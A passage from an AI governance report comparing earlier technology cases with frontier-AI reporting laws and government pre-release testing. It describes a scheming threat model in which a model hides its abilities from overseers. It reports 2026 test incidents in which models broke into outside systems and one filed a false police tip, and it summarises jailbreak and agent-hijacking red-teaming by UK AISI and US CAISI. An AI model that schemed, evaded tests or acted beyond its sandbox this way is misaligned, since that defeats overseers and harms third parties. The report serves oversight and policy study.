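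By either of two counts, the submissions left out most of the nanoscale materials on the market. The EPA compared the submissions with two public databases and identified 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. The submissions covered 28 of these, only 15 of them as commercial products. *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009), by the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, put coverage much lower, at less than 10% of more than 1,000 materials. Part of the difference is that the first figure counts chemicals and the second counts materials. One chemical can come in many sizes and shapes, and the EPA treated each as a separate material.

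The EPA called its scheme a success so far, but it was also considering using its legal powers to require information. In 2017, nine years after the launch, it required companies to report. France had made annual reporting compulsory in 2013 and received more than 3,000 declarations in the first year. The French rule also covered distributors, so the two countries' numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

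Few companies volunteered because reporting took staff time and might have invited regulation, while the benefit of better rules went to the whole industry. Companies with worrying results had the most reason not to report, so even a fairly high response rate could have left out the information regulators most needed.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in computer processors. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. Attackers can use traces of this early work to read protected data, including passwords and encryption keys. Updates can reduce the risk, but fully fixing most of the flaws requires new hardware.

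Google's Project Zero security team reported the flaws to chipmakers in June 2017. The companies then followed the usual practice of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which those who can fix a flaw learn of it first and the public learns of it when a fix is ready. Google's parent company, Alphabet, initially gave the chipmakers 90 days and let them decide whether to inform governments, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*.

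Arm, a British company that designs processors, learned of the flaws on 1 June. Within ten days it had told the customers who develop their own chips from its designs (Kim, 2018, *Testimony of Joyce Kim*), but it did not tell the US government. Intel told US cybersecurity officials only on 3 January 2018, after reports had begun to appear online. Intel's stated reason was that no hackers had exploited the flaws (Reuters, 2018).

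Several Chinese companies, including the telecoms firm Huawei, heard about the Spectre and Meltdown bugs before they were made public. Witnesses at a Senate hearing thought these companies had probably told Chinese officials, according to Defense One's *China Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs Before the US* (2018), though nobody showed that they had. The same article reported that the US government learned of the bugs only when everyone else did. But MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018) quoted the committee's chairman, John Thune, as saying that IBM alone reported contacting the government beforehand.

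The companies also left out the CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded group at Carnegie Mellon University that had spent 30 years coordinating this kind of repair. Its analyst Art Manion judged the process "reasonably successful". Competing chipmakers had cooperated, and large service providers had protected many users at once. But Manion thought the companies had put too much weight on secrecy (Manion, 2018, *Written Testimony of Art Manion*). The news came out about a week early, and many organisations had to work out what the flaws were before deciding what to do. Some updates also caused problems. Intel's made computers unstable, one from Microsoft stopped some machines from starting, and another accidentally let any user take full control of a computer.

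Companies had two reasons for not telling governments. One was the risk of a leak, which grows with every person who knows. Manion's experience suggests that this risk was manageable, since over tens of thousands of cases Manion knew of no leaks from the US government's own response teams and only a few from organisations that the centre had warned. The other reason was fairness, because governments are customers and regulators as well as defenders, and a company that sells everywhere has to decide which of them to tell. Microsoft had a programme for warning qualified governments five days before publication, but Spectre and Meltdown became public six days earlier than planned, so a warning sent five days before the planned date would have arrived a day after the news.

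The criticism had some effect. When researchers found a fourth variant in 2018, Arm told the US government before publication and sent its chief architect to Washington to brief officials. That July, the chairmen of two congressional committees warned that late notice to companies that need to test repairs can greatly increase the risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018). But early notice still depended on habit and goodwill. Senator Bill Nelson raised this worry when he asked "what about the next one?", according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process*.

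### 5G networks and aircraft altimeters

The US government had plenty of authority over 5G but had divided it among agencies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) assigns radio frequencies to commercial users, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) represents federal agencies in disputes about frequencies, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft safety.

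A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, and pilots depend on it when landing in bad weather. Altimeters use frequencies between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz. The FCC planned to auction the range from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz for 5G, and aviation experts feared that strong signals there could interfere with altimeters.

The FAA had raised the concern in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Spectrum Policy*. NATA's *Aviation Groups Call for Halt of FCC Spectrum Auction Affecting Radar Altimeters* (2020) says aviation groups had been warning the FCC since 2017. The FCC still approved the plan in early 2020. Late that year, the U.S. Department of Transportation and the FAA sent the NTIA a letter, *Expanding Flexible Use of the 3.7 to 4.2 GHz Band* (2020), asking it to seek a delay of the auction due to start on 8 December. The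 NTIA did not pass on their objections.

The NTIA's acting head at the time, Adam Candeub, defended that decision in The Hill's *Biden's FAA must learn to work with others*. He said the FAA had stayed silent through almost two years of official proceedings, had not convinced the NTIA's engineers with its evidence, and had not answered their questions. AOPA's *Aviation groups seek halt to FCC spectrum auction* reports that aviation groups cited a study that had found a "major risk" of interference. Both sides had engineers who supported them, and nobody was responsible for deciding between them.

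The auction raised nearly $80 billion, which made any later delay much more expensive. *Spectrum Management* (2021), a June 2021 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the agencies still had no clear process for settling such disagreements. That November the chairs of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) described the telecoms approach as "deploy now, fix later" and complained to the FCC that a year of work had left the agencies no closer to a solution.

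AT&T and Verizon postponed their 5G launch twice and then agreed to keep transmitters near certain airports switched off, according to Next TV's *Lawmakers Lay Into Agencies, Telecoms Over C-Band Aviation Interference Issues*. Some airports still had disruptions in early 2022. In June the two companies agreed to delay part of the service until July 2023 while airlines refitted their aircraft. That autumn the FAA still warned of more disruption unless the FCC made the safety measures compulsory (Claims Journal, *FAA Warns of Aviation Safety Risks Without U.S. Mandate on 5G Limits*, 2022). GAO (2022) noted that the agencies had generally accepted its 14 recommendations on managing frequencies but had not yet carried them out.

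The FAA may have overestimated the danger. American Action Forum's *Interagency Challenges to Allocating 5G Spectrum* points out that similar networks in other countries had worked without harmful interference. Their settings were not identical, however. More testing of altimeters between 2015 and 2020 could have narrowed the dispute without delaying anyone's network.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. On 11 December the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech. Vaccines have usually taken many years to develop.

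Regulators told developers of Covid-19 vaccines what they had to show before the developers had their trial results. In June 2020 the FDA said that a vaccine should reduce cases by at least half compared with a placebo. In October it also asked for at least two months of safety data after the final dose for at least half of the participants. British and European regulators also used rolling review, in which officials read trial data as it arrives instead of waiting for a complete application. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December.

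Manufacturing also started early. A company normally waits for good trial results before it pays for large-scale production. Through Operation Warp Speed, launched in May 2020, the US government paid several companies to start production while trials were still running. It promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine won authorisation. A failed vaccine would have cost a lot of money, but nobody outside the trials would have received it. The trials were still large, and Pfizer's had about 44,000 participants.

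Vaccine delivery and manufacturing were less ready. The US government hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020 but reached about 3 million, partly because states and hospitals had too little money and staff to give the injections. During early production, a factory in Baltimore ruined material for as many as 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

Testing before release could not find every problem. In April 2021 US regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after finding six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly 7 million recipients. A trial of about 44,000 people would almost certainly have missed a side effect that rare. Regulators caught it because they kept monitoring the vaccine after release, and they could stop the injections within days.

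### What the better outcomes had in common

Voluntary cooperation worked best when someone could compel it. The NIH could refuse grants, the NSA could hint at legislation, and vaccine makers could not sell to the public without a regulator's permission. By contrast, nanomaterial companies lost nothing by ignoring Defra, and chipmakers broke no law by telling Huawei before they told the US government. Authority alone was not enough. The 5G dispute involved more official power than almost any other case, but it went badly because nobody could settle a disagreement between agencies.

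It also helped when officials understood the technology. The NSA could understand a cryptography paper and the FDA could assess a trial, so they could give quick and specific answers. Defra and the EPA, by contrast, were asking companies to explain the risks. The companies dealing with the processor flaws had an experienced coordinator available but did not contact it.

The successful requests were narrow. The NSA asked to read particular papers, the FDA stated how effective a vaccine had to be, and the scientists at Asilomar sorted experiments by hazard. The EPA instead asked companies for whatever they knew about their materials, and it received many descriptions but very little about toxicity.

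Delay was harder once companies had committed money. Berg's committee called for its pause before a biotechnology industry had developed, whereas the FAA was trying to hold back networks for which companies had paid nearly $80 billion. Vaccine makers had also committed large sums, but the US government had taken on much of the financial risk, so a company that reported bad results had less to lose. A government that wants an honest answer from a developer may sometimes do better by sharing the cost of a delay than by threatening a penalty.

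Even the vaccine programme was weakest at the point of use, where hospitals were less prepared to give the vaccine than factories were to make it. Chipmakers had known about the processor flaws for seven months when the flaws became public, but many organisations had to start by finding out what had happened.

### Whether lasting rules need a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), written for the British think tank Chatham House, argues that governments rarely make lasting rules until something has gone badly wrong. It cites the nuclear safety agreements that followed the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and the international banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. The paper says that a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who would otherwise block them. It suggests that rapid progress on global AI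 rules may be possible only when the harm from inaction has become too great to ignore.

The drug regulators who prepared so well for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 were using powers that Congress had given them in response to earlier disasters. Congress required evidence that new drugs were safe in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed about 100 people. It required evidence that drugs worked in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001, it expanded the emergency power that the FDA would use for Covid-19 vaccines.

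Other rules have been introduced without a disaster. The NIH issued its recombinant DNA guidelines before anyone was known to have been harmed, and still has them in a much revised form. The NSA's review of papers grew out of a political quarrel and lasted at least 16 years. The EPA's compulsory reporting rule for nanomaterials took nine years, but it did not follow a disaster. All of these were national arrangements, and most involved few organisations. Wilkinson and colleagues' argument is more convincing for agreements between governments that distrust each other, which are their main concern.

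The cases Wilkinson and colleagues examine are all crises, namely the financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the Covid-19 pandemic. Studying them can show how rules follow a disaster, but not how often rules appear without one, or how often a disaster changes little. After the trouble at airports in early 2022, US agencies still had not carried out the auditors' recommendations when GAO reported later that year. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that crises "have not reliably produced good governance".

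They also found that responses to a crisis work best when they can use institutions, expertise and monitoring that already exist. The vaccine programme is an example. So even people who expect serious AI rules only after a disaster have a reason to build a testing institute now, because officials will have little time to build one during the disaster.

### How far the comparison reaches

These six well-documented cases are not a representative sample. Congress held hearings on the processor flaws and on 5G because people were angry, and those hearings produced much of the record. A flaw that companies and officials repaired quietly might have left no record, so successful cooperation may be more common than it looks. The cases are also mostly American. Several conditions appeared together in the successes, and with so few cases nobody can work out how much each contributed. The FDA, for example,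 had legal power, expert staff, a narrow question and public money behind it.

Some of the methods used for earlier technologies are hard to copy for frontier AI. A vaccine has one main purpose, so the FDA could ask for a single number. A frontier model has no comparable number, except perhaps for a single ability such as hacking. Biologists in 1974 faced little commercial competition and depended heavily on public grants, whereas an AI developer that pauses alone may lose customers to a rival and would be little affected by losing a research grant.

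AI development is also faster. The EPA spent two and a half years designing its nanomaterials scheme, while Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only 15 weeks after its staff first had access to Mythos Preview, the model before it. A government that starts consulting on a procedure when it first hears of a model will still be consulting when the model is released, so it needs a procedure ready beforehand.

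AI is easier to deal with in some ways. Only a few companies build frontier models, fewer than there were cryptographers in 1980, and officials can know all of them. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, whereas nobody could retrieve Merkle's paper from 8,000 computer sites.

The processor flaws are the closest parallel to an AI model's ability to attack software, because in both cases a few companies know about a danger while many others have to make the repairs. But a processor flaw does no damage until somebody exploits it, whereas an AI model can do harm before its release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

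## What developers tell governments, and when

A government that wants to know what an unreleased model can do usually has to ask the company that built it, because that company chose the training data, reserved the computing power and ran the tests. Officials see what the company publishes, often on release day and sometimes later. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card that August, according to Pistillo and Stix's *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024).

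Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, call this an "information deficit" and argue that it has often caught regulators off guard. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act, for example, did not address general-purpose models. Pistillo and Stix add that poorly informed regulators can write rules that are too strict or too weak.

Governments can learn little from public records about the dangers developers find before release. The AI Incident Database, which had more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, covers harm that released systems have done. It does not track near misses, or dangers that a developer has found but have not yet hurt anyone. In 2021, researchers proposed that governments monitor AI development themselves, but an outside observer cannot see the results of a company's private tests.

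### How a report works

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has the fullest list of what to report. It is the safety chapter of a code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories write a Model Report on each model that could cause large-scale harm. The report describes how they trained the model, which versions they will release, what safeguards they have added and where those safeguards fall short. It includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge more than a score. Signatories must also explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and what would change that judgment, and outline how they expect to develop the model over the next six months, which gives officials some notice of the next model. They report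 accidents in separate incident reports.

How useful these reports are depends largely on what triggers them. A threshold based on computing power gives the earliest warning. Developers reserve computing power well before training, so they can know in advance that a model will cross the threshold, a point made in the AI Act's explanatory text (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*). But computing power measures the size of the effort, not what the model can do, and as training becomes more efficient, a model below the threshold can match last year's largest. Test results give officials more information about the danger, but they come later, and only if somebody runs the right test. A planned release is easy to recognise, but by then the company may have promised the model to customers. An incident report comes after something has gone wrong.

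Some rules require a report every few months. This avoids arguments about what is important enough to report, but AI projects can be very quick. A 2024 US government proposal covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and computing clusters able to perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days, or about a month at 40% of its theoretical speed. A company could start and finish a training run between two quarterly reports, so it mattered that each report also had to cover plans for the next six months, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

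Kolt and colleagues argue that a government body receiving developers' reports should have good security, technical skill, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. Few bodies have all four. CAISI understands frontier models but cannot order a company to change one. California sends its reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles wildfires and earthquakes. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending reports on hacking to a cybersecurity agency and reports on pathogens to a biosecurity agency.

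A government agency that receives information from a developer can ask more questions, request the model for its own tests, warn other agencies or press for stronger safeguards. If it has the power, it can also restrict the release.

### Matching information to recipients

Kolt and colleagues, ten researchers from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, propose a scheme that sorts information by who needs it.

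| Information | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, computing power, data, expected uses | Governments only |
| Risks and harms | Test results, dangerous capabilities, accidents and near misses | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards against misuse, monitoring, security standards, staff screening | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |

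The aim is to keep commercial secrets from competitors while letting everyone learn about dangers. In cybersecurity, for instance, a developer would tell only the government where its data centres are and what hardware they contain. It would give the government, other developers and outside experts any evidence that its model can find and exploit software flaws. It could also tell only some government agencies about the most dangerous capabilities.

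Developers would receive information only if they contributed some. Kolt and colleagues call this reciprocity, and it would give companies an incentive to report, which the nanomaterials schemes lacked. They also suggest a kind of bond that each developer would pay on joining and get back in instalments for as long as it took part in good faith.

The categories overlap more than the table shows. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions is both a safeguard and a commercial asset, so it could belong in either group. Test results can also be commercially valuable, because a rival that learns a capability is possible has a reason to pursue it, even without knowing how the first company achieved it.

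Kolt and colleagues also leave open whether a report should be due a set number of days before release or when a model reaches some level of capability or risk. They note that such a level may be harder to define.

### Reporting the precursors of dangerous capabilities

Pistillo and Stix, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reviewed voluntary frameworks from the United States, Canada, the G7 and the OECD, and found that none required companies to share information about capabilities before release. Their proposal on timing builds on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024. In those commitments, leading developers promised to share details with trusted bodies, including their home governments, but only "as appropriate" and without setting a date.

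The scheme starts from a red line, a level of risk that would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Developers and testing institutes then work backwards to the simpler skills a model would need first, which Pistillo and Stix call precursory capabilities. They compare these to the skills of a burglar, who cannot open a vault without knowing about locks, cannot work on a lock without skill with tools, and cannot use tools without being able to hold them. The idea comes from the event trees that engineers use to study how nuclear accidents develop.

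The precursors are grouped into zones by how close they are to the red line. A developer would report each one to a testing institute as soon as its own tests detected it. The institute would guard reports from the later zones more closely, and would alert institutes in other countries that could keep the information secure.

The worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The earliest precursors include a model's ability to reason about itself and the fact that others can affect it. Further along, the model can reason that people oversee it and that its goals differ from theirs. Close to the red line, it can hide its abilities during tests, even under strong oversight.

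This would give officials much more warning than a report on release day, but the warning may be hard to interpret. Officials can rule out an attack if a model lacks a skill the attack requires, but they learn much less if it has the skill, because it may still be unable to carry out the attack. The early zones could therefore produce many reports about models that are nowhere near dangerous. Officials would also need some idea of how fast models usually move from one zone to the next before they could tell a hospital when to be ready. The scheme also depends on developers running the right tests and on models gaining capabilities in roughly the expected order.

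Pistillo and Stix are also more cautious than Kolt and colleagues about what rivals should learn, because they worry that news of one company's progress could push others to hurry and cut corners on safety. For a similar reason, Toby Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers wait until deployment to share detailed results. Pistillo and Stix think a neutral institute that keeps results confidential would remove much of the need to wait.

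### The reporting laws

Since 2023, governments have adopted or proposed several compulsory reporting rules. Most of them depend on a release or an incident.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule under US Executive Order 14110 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or a very large cluster, including plans | Every quarter | Bureau of Industry and Security | $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both | Never final; order rescinded January 2025 |
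| EU AI Act | Model meets the threshold for high-impact capabilities, or the developer learns that it will | Two weeks | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Release, or a serious incident | By release, with up to 15 business days' delay; 2 to 15 days for incidents | EU AI Office | None of its own, but the Act's fines apply to the duties behind it | Voluntary; most relevant developers have signed |
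| California's SB 53 | Internal-use risk assessment, or a critical safety incident | Every three months or another reasonable schedule; 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority for the 24-hour reports | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Internal-use risk assessment, or a critical safety incident | Every three months or another agreed schedule; 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; another suitable authority for the 24-hour reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

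President Biden's order told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of the most powerful models, including the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. The order set a lower computing threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. It would have required developers to notify BIS of their plans and then answer follow-up questions, with penalties under the Defense Production Act, the statute on which the order relied. BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. No federal requirement has replaced it, though members of Congress have proposed laws that would go further.

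The EU rule also starts with computing power. As passed in 2024, the Act presumed that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations had high-impact capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the two weeks can begin when the developer learns that a model will meet the condition, which may be before training starts. Pistillo and Stix think two weeks is too long to wait for news of a dangerous capability. It is short enough for notice of a planned training run that will last months. The bigger weakness is that officials may learn little from an early notice except that a large model is coming.

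The details come much later, because the code gives a developer until the day of release to send the AI Office its full Model Report. The developer can take another 15 business days if the office thinks it is acting in good faith and it immediately sends an interim report justifying the release. The public could therefore have a model for three weeks before European officials see the full test results. Officials may learn some of this earlier in "technical compliance dialogues", meetings they have held with developers since August 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as the preferred first step.

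The office has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and restrict or recall the model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out the fines. The office does not depend entirely on what companies choose to tell it, because people who work with a developer can report possible violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But the office may not have enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found its planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

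The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This second requirement is the law's most useful provision for early warning because it does not depend on a release. However, the state cannot use it to delay a model, and the largest fine for a violation is $1 million, only 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold.

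New York's legislators copied much of California's law but shortened the deadline for reporting incidents. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers have 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so they cannot gain time by prolonging an investigation. An earlier version would have given the state's attorney general access to companies' full safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version, signed in March 2026, instead created an office to supervise large developers and let it write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Those developers pay for the office.

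### What makes companies willing to tell

Fines are better at making a company disclose what it knows than at making it look for problems. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. Protecting those who report is therefore partly a way to encourage better testing.

Companies' first concern is protecting their secrets. California and New York both exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests and limit which officials can read the summaries. New York's exemption still applies if the office that receives a report passes it to another part of government. In the EU, developers give the AI Office the full Model Report, except for anything national security law requires them to remove, but they can leave sensitive commercial information out of the version they publish.

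Pistillo and Stix would go further and classify the most dangerous findings as state secrets. In the United States, this would also exempt them from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. A serious drawback is that a water company whose staff have no security clearance could not read the warning. Intelligence agencies partly solve this problem with a tearline, a section of a secret report that recipients can act on without learning its sources or methods. Pistillo and Stix suggest something similar for exchanges between testing institutes. A tearline that listed the systems hospitals need to repair, without describing how a model broke into them, might be at least as valuable.

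Developers' reputations are harder to protect. Kolt and colleagues propose removing developers' names from reports that go to competitors and outside experts, but they admit that readers may recognise a company from its tests. That seems likely, because so few companies build frontier models.

Developers also risk being sued over what they report. Kolt and colleagues recommend safe harbours, legal provisions that protect a company from liability arising from its reports. Pistillo and Stix find precedents in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives part of the penalty for organisations that disclose their own violations, and EU law protects banks that report suspected money laundering in good faith. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious AI incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under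 the EU AI Act* that it remains to be seen whether this principle will hold in practice. California's law keeps the report out of public files but gives no immunity from lawsuits over the harm, which is probably as far as the protection should go. If a report removed all liability, a careless developer could avoid paying for an accident by reporting it promptly.

Pistillo and Stix think it helps that most testing institutes are not regulators, because companies can speak to them more freely. But Kolt and colleagues want the information to go to bodies with the legal authority to respond. Experience with earlier technologies suggests that governments should keep some authority in reserve. Both aims can be met if one body receives the information and another uses the legal powers. The EU AI Office does both jobs, so Pistillo and Stix suggest a firewall between the staff who receive sensitive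 findings and those who enforce the law.

Antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, is mainly a problem when developers talk to each other. A company that tells an agency its release date has not made an agreement with a rival. If several companies exchange release dates, or agree to hold back a capability for 60 days, a court might treat this as an agreement to restrict supply, even if their motive was safety. Informal encouragement from officials may not protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the US Supreme Court held that oil companies would not have been immune from liability for fixing prices even if government employees had known about it and tacitly approved.

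Both proposals reduce this risk. Kolt and colleagues would have each developer share its training plans and expected uses only with the government, and Pistillo and Stix would have an institute act as an intermediary between rival developers. A joint delay would need a firmer legal basis, such as an official order or an exemption passed by a legislature. As a precedent, Congress exempted companies from antitrust law in 2015 when they share information about cyber threats, though the exemption would expire unless renewed.

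### The test incidents of 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed or confirmed that their models had reached real outside systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) explained that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Some of the models involved in these companies' incidents were already on the market, but developers test new models the same way before release. If a report is due only on release day, officials could learn of a break-in weeks after it happened.

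The incident rules in California and New York would probably not have helped much. Both states count an event as a critical safety incident only if it involves death, injury, or harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The one exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. A model that breaks into a company during a test without hurting anyone or hiding anything meets none of these conditions, so New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would not apply.

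The EU code covers the whole life of a model. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, whether or not anyone was hurt. But the AI Office could not yet impose fines when the first such incident happened in July.

Even the European deadline begins only when the developer learns that its model was involved. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic took about two months to detect and report something its model had done on a police website. A five-day deadline would not have helped Anthropic notice sooner. To notice sooner, developers need to monitor their own tests closely. A government that wants to hear in time could ask for notice before the riskiest tests begin.

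Near misses would need a separate reporting trigger. Kolt and colleagues include them in the information developers should share, and a model's unplanned entry into an outside system is also the kind of early sign that Pistillo and Stix want institutes to hear about immediately. The organisation that runs the system has the most urgent need to know, since it may have to fix the vulnerability the model used. None of the reporting rules compared here requires a developer to tell that organisation.

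## How governments test models before release

Officials who rely on a developer's report learn only about the dangers the developer looked for. If they test the model themselves, they can check the developer's results and look for problems it missed. Britain began testing models this way around the start of 2024, and the United States followed later that year. Both countries' institutes need the developer's consent, unlike the EU's AI Office.

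### From public promises to agreements

In July 2023 seven US companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release, partly with independent experts. Eight more joined in September. The companies did not promise to let the government do the testing.

That November, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On the second day, a group of governments and leading developers agreed that states should help test new models before and after release. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks but did not join the agreement on testing. The agreement was only a statement of intent, but Britain and the United States then created organisations that could act on it. Britain launched AISI that month, and the United States set up its own AI Safety Institute, which later became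 CAISI.

By February 2024, UK AISI had already taken on 23 more researchers and begun testing models before release, according to a progress report by the institute. But in April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute early access.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US institute, according to THE Journal's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute to Collaborate with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Such a memorandum sets out how two parties mean to work together, and usually neither can enforce it in court. The agreements let the institute examine major new models before and after release. The institute would also suggest safety improvements and work on them with its British counterpart, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). The two institutes had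 agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and exchange staff.

Their first joint results came late in the year. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. The US testers used publicly known methods to get past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best of the comparison models. Both sets of results were published after the models had been released. The report on Claude came out on 19 November, four weeks after its release.

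President Trump cancelled Biden's order but kept the institute. In June 2025 his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI and told it to focus more on national security and foreign AI. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit its new instructions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft the same day.

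### Two institutes and one product

The fullest public account of an evaluation concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product released in July 2025 that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. Both institutes examined it. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The US government's account, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), confirms that the work led to security improvements, but it describes no flaws and refers readers to the companies.

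AISI began testing in May, about two months before the release, to find out whether someone could get the product to help with biological weapons. OpenAI gave AISI versions of the model with some refusals removed, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, and the company's internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for signs of danger. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could continue after attempts that would have got a customer banned.

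The government testers had more help than any real attacker would have had. This help was meant to save time, because testers who know how a safeguard works can find in weeks a weakness that an outsider might take much longer to discover.

The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards on almost any forbidden question. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI dealt with some by changing the product or how it enforced its rules, and others by retraining the classifiers that screen conversations. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated work. Developing one also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed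 and banned anyone who tried.

CAISI instead studied whether an outsider could take over the agent while it was working for someone else. It used early access to learn how the system was built, but it attacked the released version. Its team found two flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with a way of manipulating the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

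The flaws were fixed quickly, but customers were already using the product when CAISI found them. Early access had helped CAISI prepare to find them. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work with the institutes can achieve more than a single test before each release.

Neither institute could have ordered the repairs. NIST describes the purpose of its agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", and the developer decides what to do with a finding. OpenAI had good reason to act because the flaws endangered its customers and were easy to fix. Anthropic published a similar account that September, reporting that one weakness had led it to redesign part of its safeguards. A company would face a much harder decision if it could remove a danger only by postponing a launch for several months.

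### A network built to resist attack

AISI measures hacking ability partly with short exercises that test one skill at a time. By spring 2026 it had 95 of them at four levels of difficulty, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the hardest group, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. To test whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end, the institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks with no real data.

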